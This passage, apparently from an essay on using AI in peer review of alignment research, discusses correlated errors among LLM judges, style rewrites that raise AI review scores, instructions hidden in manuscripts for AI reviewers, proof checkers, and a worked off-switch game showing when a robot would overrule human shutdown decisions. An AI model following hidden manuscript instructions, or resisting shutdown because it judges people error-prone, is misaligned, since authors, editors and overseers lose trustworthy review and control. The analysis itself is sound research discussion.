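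Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation is the more reliable of the two. It is often more consistent, but models will also agree if they respond to the same irrelevant features. According to *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), Baumann and colleagues found excessive agreement among AI reviewers of ICLR 2026 submissions. They also raised the AI scores of 60 papers with automatic rewrites that mostly changed the style and added no new experiments. Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that authors could also hide instructions to the AI in a manuscript.

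Researchers can measure how much a panel's agreement is worth by looking at its mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\rho = 0.391$. A panel of $n$ such judges carries as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

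All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judges, $n_{\text{eff}}$, can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

Varying the panel has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly among more accurate models. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

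These judges weren't reviewing papers, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the danger is probably at least as great in conceptual alignment. Language models learn from public text, including the field's forums, so several AI reviewers may share a false premise that human reviewers also learned there.

### Philosophical and conceptual arguments

None of these trials tested AI reviewers on philosophy papers, and published tests of this kind seem to be rare. The papers in Jin's trial are the closest in subject, but they came from conferences where a reviewer can usually ask for another experiment. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that AI reviewers complained more often than people about missing comparisons with other methods, which is little use for a paper whose contribution is a definition.

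Someone could run a suitable test cheaply by planting errors in prose arguments, such as calling Hubinger and colleagues' three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment sufficient, or deleting a premise that the conclusion needs. Including unaltered copies would show how often the AI raises false alarms. The arguments should be unpublished, because a model may remember the original of a famous one. The test would show whether an AI reviewer can follow an argument, but not whether it can judge premises about future systems, since nobody knows whether those premises are true.

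### How the Alignment Journal plans to use AI

In 2026, before it opened to submissions, the Alignment Journal set out its plans for using AI, with finding reviewers as the first priority. Ordinary matching software relies partly on who cites whom, so it can miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different vocabularies and never cite each other. A language model might find it. This is a sensible place to start, because good suggestions enlarge the reviewer pool and an editor can dismiss bad ones.

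The journal also planned to run AI checks before an editor decides whether to send a paper to reviewers. The AI would look for serious problems that the editor can confirm from a quoted paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake or a standard counterargument that the author has ignored. If the checks proved accurate, the journal might later return flagged papers to their authors automatically. Authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. Jin's results are a reason to introduce automatic returns slowly, because a system that treats half the objections it raises as decisive would send back many good papers.

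Reviewers would also get an AI report, probably bought from a specialist service for about $30, but only after submitting their own. This should stop them from anchoring on it. However, the journal planned to let reviewers use any AI tools they like, as long as they tick a box to disclose it. Two reviewers who consulted the same chatbot could then submit reports that look independent but contain the same mistake. The disclosure would be more useful if it named the model.

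In the longer term, the managing editors are interested in having an AI arbitrate between authors and reviewers. They expect this to work much better for disputes about facts than for disputes about importance. For example, an AI might settle whether earlier papers had already allowed unlimited delays, one of the points on which MIRI's reviewers contradicted each other in 2016.

### What a proof checker settles

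Proof checkers avoid the problem of persuasive but mistaken reviewers. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, so the author's reputation and prose style don't affect the result.

The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). It was 17 million lines long, far more than any referee could read. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's users and developers certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities,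 November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also ran computer checks that confirmed the result and a later 76,000-line version of the proof (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

People still have to check that a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis proves the right statement and uses no extra assumptions. They can leave the rest to the program. The statement is short, and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. An alignment theorem usually has no such agreed statement, because its author had to invent definitions of terms like "deception" or "control".

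In the five-round game from Hubinger and colleagues' paper, for example, Lean could confirm that $p = 5/9$ gives the highest value of the formula for expected visits, but not that the formula matches the rules they had in mind. A mismatch between the two may be why they got 0.61. Lean will also accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, because the theorem is correct even though it applies to nothing.

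### A theorem about an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) contains a formal result about when a robot will let people switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The action is worth $U$ to the person and switching off is worth 0, but the robot is unsure what $U$ is.

If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of $E[U]$, the average value of acting, and 0. If it waits, a rational person who knows $U$ will allow the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is therefore worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, and

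$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[U],0).$$

This is true because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth $6-4=2$ on average, but waiting is worth 6, because the person will block the action whenever it is harmful. A robot that tries to give people what they want, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

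Lean could check this inequality in a few lines. It couldn't check whether real people know what an action is worth to them and choose accordingly. Suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$6(1-e)-4e=6-10e,$$

so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 0.4. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth $9-10e$. It should then overrule anyone who is wrong more than one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes. Lean could verify theorems about them too, but it can't tell an editor which version describes the people who will supervise advanced AI.

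Other doubts concern what the model leaves out. The robot in the game can't deceive the person about $U$, although a real system might. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to maximise $U$, but training may produce a system with some other goal. A machine-learning researcher can assess whether that is likely, and a philosopher can ask whether one number can represent what people want.

A formal proof can still make these reviewers' work easier. To state the theorem in Lean, the author has to write down every assumption, so reviewers don't have to hunt for missing ones. A journal that asked for such a proof with each mathematical paper could have its referees concentrate on the definitions. AI reviewers could help them by suggesting situations that satisfy the definitions but in which the theorem gives no real safety. A person would still have to judge whether each situation matters.
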